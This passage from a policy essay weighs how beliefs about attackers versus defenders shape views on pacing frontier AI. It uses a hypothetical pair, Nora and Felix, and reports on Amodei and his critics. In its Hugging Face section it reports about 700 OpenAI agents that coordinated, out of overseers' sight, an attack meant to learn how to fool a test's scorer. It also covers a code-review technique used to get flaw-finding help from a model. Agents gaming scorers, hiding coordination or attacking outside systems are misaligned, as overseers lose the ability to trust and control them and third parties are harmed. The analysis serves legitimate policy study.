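The Amazon report is also good evidence for a common objection to selective pacing, that a tool for finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix any flaws in it, as a defender would. Anthropic has since trained a filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time, but says the filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

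Attackers and defenders don't need exactly the same help from AI. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest training models for work that favors defenders, such as writing patches, sorting through alerts and keeping a list of an organization's machines. A better list of a hospital's infusion pumps, for example, is of little use to a criminal gang unless the gang can get hold of it. It is harder to help only defenders find software flaws, because they often have to make a program fail to prove that a flaw is real, and that is close to writing an attack. For this skill, it makes more sense to restrict who can use the model and when than to judge each request by its wording.

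Another objection is that developers can't choose which skills a general model learns. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a hard step in designing the harmless viruses that deliver gene therapies, a skill that could also help someone design dangerous ones. Nobody had specifically trained the model for this, yet it beat specialized protein models. CSIS observes that new models' overall ability rises fairly predictably, but that individual skills rise unevenly and there is no agreed way to forecast which will improve sharply.

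Developers can test each finished model for dangerous skills and restrict the ones they find. This can let them release the useful skills without the dangerous ones, even though nobody could separate the two in training. It works only as well as the tests and safeguards do. The model also still exists, so someone could steal it, and rivals know that such a model can be built. Narrow tools such as AlphaFold partly avoid these problems.

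A developer might also try to slow frontier AI development by limiting the use of its models for AI research. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Anthropic secretly did this with Fable and stopped after researchers accused it of sabotage. An open policy might have caused less anger, but it would still be hard to separate AI research from other uses, since AI researchers spend much of their time on ordinary programming.

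### People left out, and people who don't obey

Restricted access tends to favor large American companies. Ee and Kraprayoon make this complaint about the first members of Project Glasswing, and the partial reopening of Mythos on June 26 covered only US organizations. A local company that supplies software to a hospital in Kenya may not get access until attackers have a similar model.

But giving everyone the model on the same day wouldn't make the hospital safe either, because an extortion gang could start using it that evening. The hospital mostly needs somebody to fix its software and help it install the fix, whether the flaw was found in Nairobi or California. The complaint is more serious when nobody with access works on the software the hospital uses. Developers could then give the local software company access, or scan its software themselves. OpenAI has proposed extending its access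 program to allied democracies over time, which would still leave out many countries.

Restrictions also bind only the people who obey them. CSIS reports that most assessments expect China to match the new models' hacking abilities in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. American rules on access can do little against a state like that, so the useful response is to fix software and prepare hospitals. Restrictions can still delay criminals who rely on open-weight models, which have recently trailed the leading models in hacking ability by four to seven months. That delay is worth having if defenders use it. Developers can also make their models harder to copy. Fable has filters meant to stop rivals from training their own models on its answers, which would slow followers without slowing Anthropic.

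### What Nora and Felix would still disagree about

Selective pacing could settle many of the practical disputes between Nora and Felix. Nora wants defenders to have the best models quickly, and Felix wants attackers to wait. Vetted access gives Nora much of what she wants and also helps Felix. Neither has a reason to oppose paying maintainers to read reports or testing a model before its release, provided the tests are quick and the rules are clear.

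They would still disagree about whether to train the next general model. The same training could give it the skill to design drugs, repair software and break into networks, so a company can't speed up the first two without also speeding up the third. Access rules matter only after the model exists. Felix expects attackers to get hold of its skills eventually, and Nora thinks people would lose its benefits if nobody trained it.

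Suppose selective pacing halved the net delay that each of them expects. In the earlier model, without any alignment penalty, Nora's best speed would rise from 4 to 8 and Felix's from 1 to 2, so hers would still be four times his. But Felix would find a faster pace much easier to accept. At a speed of 2, he would expect a total risk of 0.04 instead of the original 0.10. Nora would expect about 0.02 at that speed, roughly twice what she would expect at her own best speed of 8.

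## What advocates of different speeds say about misuse

Nora and Felix agree about everything except attackers and defenders. Real people who argue about the speed of AI also disagree about alignment, China and how soon AI will cure diseases, so their views on misuse may have little to do with the speed they want. One way to check is to take each argument, change only what its author believes about attackers and defenders, and see whether the conclusion still follows. (This tests the reasons people have published, and some of them may have others.)

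### The same fear at two speeds

Amodei changed his mind about speed within a year. In January 2026 he published a long essay on the dangers of AI. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) reports that one of his biggest fears was that AI could guide an ordinary person through making and releasing a biological weapon. He wanted companies to block such help, and governments to pass laws and invest in faster vaccines and better protective equipment. Anthropic was already running filters against bioweapons requests, and in some models these filters made up close to 5% of the cost of answering users.

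This fear didn't lead Amodei to ask for a general slowdown. Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026) reports that he thought in January that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarizes his advice to democracies as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

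By September his position had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow how fast they improve their models. He listed cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks, along with loss of control and economic disruption. But he said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face.

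*Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, by 龙, describes a CBS interview on September 13 in which the host asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, whether AI could really kill everyone. Amodei first mentioned the reports he reads every morning about people trying to use Anthropic's models to develop biological weapons. Biology students complain that the safeguards make the models useless to them, but he said he would rather put up with the mockery than find that someone had used Claude to kill people.

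He feared biological misuse in both January and September but wanted a slowdown only in September, which suggests that other beliefs changed his mind. Misuse may still have played a part, because he had also become more hopeful that a slowdown was possible, and that hope could have turned an old worry into a reason to slow down. His fear may also have grown, since Anthropic had published a new report on attempted misuse two days before the interview.

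### The attack on Hugging Face

Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents began communicating on a message board during a safety test, and about 700 of them coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack's main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked and how to fool it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi writes that OpenAI had been training models with access to a shared message board for months and discovered this only after the attack.

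Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was a case of misalignment rather than misuse. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimates the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

The amount of damage also depends on how well everyone else has secured their computers. Misaligned agents building a botnet need machines to hijack, just as an extortion gang would. If Amodei came to expect nearly all of those machines to be secure within a year, his forecast would be much less alarming, although OpenAI would still have failed to control its agents. Beliefs about defense can therefore affect how fast someone wants AI to develop, even if they worry only about misalignment.

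The economics blogger Noah Smith makes a similar argument about biology in his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. He thinks there is a substantial chance that viruses designed by AI will kill most people within a decade or two. He thinks it may be a secondary question whether a lone individual, a doomsday cult or a rogue AI agent releases them. He says slowing AI could conceivably give people time to secure biological laboratories and improve alignment.

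Smith only tentatively favors slowing down, but his reason depends more on the balance between attack and defense than Amodei's. The threat from cults and lone individuals would remain even if alignment were perfect. Cheap protection against any virus, whoever made it, would remove most of his reason for slowing down.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Amodei's other reason, recursive self-improvement, is mainly about losing control, but it can also be a reason to fear misuse. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk posted on the EA Forum, warns that a period of accelerated progress could make misuse significantly worse, partly because very dangerous capabilities might emerge during it.

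In the earlier model, if automated research raised the speed of AI development from Felix's choice to Nora's, the risk Felix expects would roughly double and the risk Nora expects would roughly halve. Leaving alignment aside, faster AI development is bad news for someone who thinks defenders trail by two years and good news for someone who thinks they trail by six months.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 is also mainly about automated research. Its signatories, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". People who disagree about today's speed can support this request, because it is for the ability to slow down later.

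Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, find three claims in the letter:

1. Companies are close to fully automating AI research.
2. Doing so would pose serious risks.
3. Being able to slow it down is a good way to deal with those risks.

Someone who fears only terrorists and someone who fears only misaligned AI could both accept all three claims, so we can't tell from the signatures how many people belong to each group. Fist and Khan want the United States to prepare now, with policies that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. They think good preparation might even let AI advance faster and spread more widely than it does today.

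### What Amodei would do with the time

Amodei writes mostly about what AI researchers could do with the time gained by slowing down. We'd expect someone who wants to slow down because of misuse to use that time on defenses such as software updates, respirators and vaccine factories. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the areas he has in mind, including running AI companies more carefully, alignment, understanding what happens inside models, and testing them. Better testing would also help against misuse.

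He also says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the alignment problems of powerful ones. That follows if the purpose of a pause is alignment research. Felix might have wanted one anyway, since a hospital could have replaced its old equipment and a city could have bought respirators in 2023 without studying any AI model.

Amodei treats misuse separately from speed in his proposals for international agreements. HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車* describes four levels of agreement, each harder to reach than the last. Countries could first ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, then agree to test models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The third level would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and the fourth would limit or pause AI as a whole, which Amodei considers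 unlikely. The first two levels deal most directly with misuse, and neither requires anyone to develop AI more slowly, apart from the time testing takes.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) comes close to Nora's view of defense. He writes that well-directed AI will probably be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He also thinks that whether someone can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developer has built and tested. But he rejects rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he wants developers to slow down at the stage he considers most dangerous.

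So a person can hold a belief like Nora's and still want to go more slowly, because of the alignment risk that she and Felix set aside at first. Even if Amodei became certain that defenders would stop every human attacker, he would still have recursive self-improvement and misaligned agents as reasons to slow down.

The measures he chose fit these reasons. He proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. This could delay the later models, but it wouldn't keep the new one from attackers any longer. Someone mainly worried about attacks on hospitals would delay the new model's public release and let defenders use it in the meantime.

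One of Anthropic's own delays has more to do with misuse. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment. Preventing theft of the parameters can lengthen defenders' head start. But better security can also stop a misaligned model from copying itself elsewhere, so beliefs about misuse aren't the only reason to support even this measure.

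### A much longer slowdown

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project that Amodei doesn't go far enough. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

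Lifland also estimates how much Amodei's measures would delay AI development. Based on his group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that could do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, which would delay these two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it lasted. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

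New evidence about hospitals or vaccines would hardly affect Lifland's main argument. Even if defenders could stop every criminal and terrorist, he would still want the pause because researchers wouldn't know how to align superintelligent AI. His position resembles the case in the earlier model where the alignment cost was so high that Nora and Felix chose nearly the same speed.

thezvi is another critic who wants more caution than Amodei does. He grants that for today's systems, safeguards solve most of the problems in practice, apart from economic and social effects. But he considers even Anthropic's best safety practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. He can therefore be fairly relaxed about what people do with current models and still want developers to slow down.

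### Misuse by rival states

So far, worry about misuse has been a reason to slow down or has made no difference, but it can be a reason to keep going when the feared attacker is a government. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. In January he had warned that such states could use AI for repression, which would also be misuse.

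His fear of terrorists therefore gives him a reason to slow AI development, while his fear of autocracies gives him a reason not to pause it. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his view that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. If he stopped fearing what autocracies would do with AI, he would lose one of his three objections to a pause, leaving the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely.

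thezvi suggests a question that would show how much this objection matters. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country took part. If Amodei said yes, his objection would be mostly about rivals. If he said no, it would depend more on the benefits of AI.

Rival states also limit how much time a slowdown can gain, much as trailing companies do when only the frontier companies slow down. If Chinese developers are ten months behind American ones and keep working at the same speed, the Americans can delay a capability by at most ten months without losing their lead, whether they slow down a lot for a short time or slightly for years. To gain more time, they would have to lengthen their lead or persuade China to slow down too.

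Amodei wants both a wider American lead and negotiated limits. The Indian Express reports that he supports tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models, and thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate. Lifland thinks the American lead falls far short of the many years required, so he puts more weight on an international deal. If China refused, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". His beliefs about China would then also affect his preferred speed, although he may fear China losing control of its AI as much as China misusing it.

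### Arguments for speed

People who want to go fast don't always base their case on defense either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Proof that AI helps ransomware gangs wouldn't refute this argument, since a government could tolerate more crime to beat a rival. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion that includes a reply to Amodei by the investor David Sacks, raises the cancer cures that might be lost to an 18-month pause. Those cures would be valuable whether attackers or defenders had the advantage in cybersecurity.

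Andreessen's and LeCun's arguments depend more on the balance between attackers and defenders. If attackers could win with worse systems than defenders have, both men would need a different answer to misuse, although Andreessen could still appeal to AI's other benefits.

The table shows how two changes of mind would probably affect the speed each person wants, judging by their published reasons.

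| Person | Speed now | If defenders could stop every human attacker | If attackers kept a lasting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slower, without a pause | Still slower, because of misalignment | Probably slower still, unless rival states would gain |
| Lifland | A pause, then years of slow progress | No change | No change |
| Smith | Perhaps slower | Little reason to slow down, if the same defenses stopped rogue AI | A stronger reason to slow down |
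| LeCun | Fast | No change | His reply to misuse would fail |
| Trump | Fast | No change | No clear change, since his reason is winning |

Nielsen may be the clearest example of someone who would still be concerned if alignment were perfect, because he expects an aligned system to help people discover "recipes for ruin".

### A survey that could separate the reasons

These are a few prominent people who chose to publish their views, so we can't tell from them how common each kind of reasoning is. A survey could test more directly whether beliefs about attackers and defenders affect the speed people want.

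To test whether fear of misuse affects how fast people want AI to develop, researchers should assign people at random to read different descriptions of the same future. Asking people about both wouldn't be enough. Those who worry about terrorists may also worry about misaligned AI, so their answers could be correlated even if fear of misuse had no effect on the speed they prefer.

Survey participants could all read that AI systems will almost certainly do what their users ask. Half would then read that hospitals need six months to protect themselves after criminals gain a new AI skill, and the other half that hospitals need two years. Participants would then say how fast companies should train more capable models, from stopping altogether to four times the current speed. Separate questions should cover releasing models and spending on defenses, because people who say AI should slow down may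 mean any of these.

Survey participants may not believe what they read about alignment. Someone who reads about hospitals that can't defend themselves may become more pessimistic about AI in general. Researchers should therefore ask everyone afterward how likely they think AI is to act against its users' wishes. If the two groups gave different answers, the survey would have failed to hold beliefs about alignment fixed.

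Suppose half of those who read about a six-month delay want slower development, compared with 60% of those who read about the two-year delay. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A larger version could also vary the description of alignment. If real people reason like Nora and Felix in the earlier model, the length of the hospitals' delay should matter much less to people told that alignment is far from solved. If the longer delay raised support for slowing down by ten percentage points among people told that alignment is nearly solved, and had no effect on the others, detecting that difference would take about 780 people in each of four groups, or roughly 3,100 in all.

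Researchers could also tell some people that hospitals can protect themselves with existing tools, and others that hospitals need a model nobody has trained yet. If Nora's argument is right, the second group will want faster development. If both groups gave the same answer, people who say they want speed for the sake of defense might not be thinking about which defenses need it.

Researchers could usefully put the same questions to forecasters who have already estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Their estimates have differed by a factor of 200 or more, so they include people who really hold opposite beliefs about misuse. After giving their preferred speed, they could say what speed they would want if they came to accept the opposing forecast. Someone who came to think an epidemic 200 times as likely and still chose the same speed would need some other reason for that choice.
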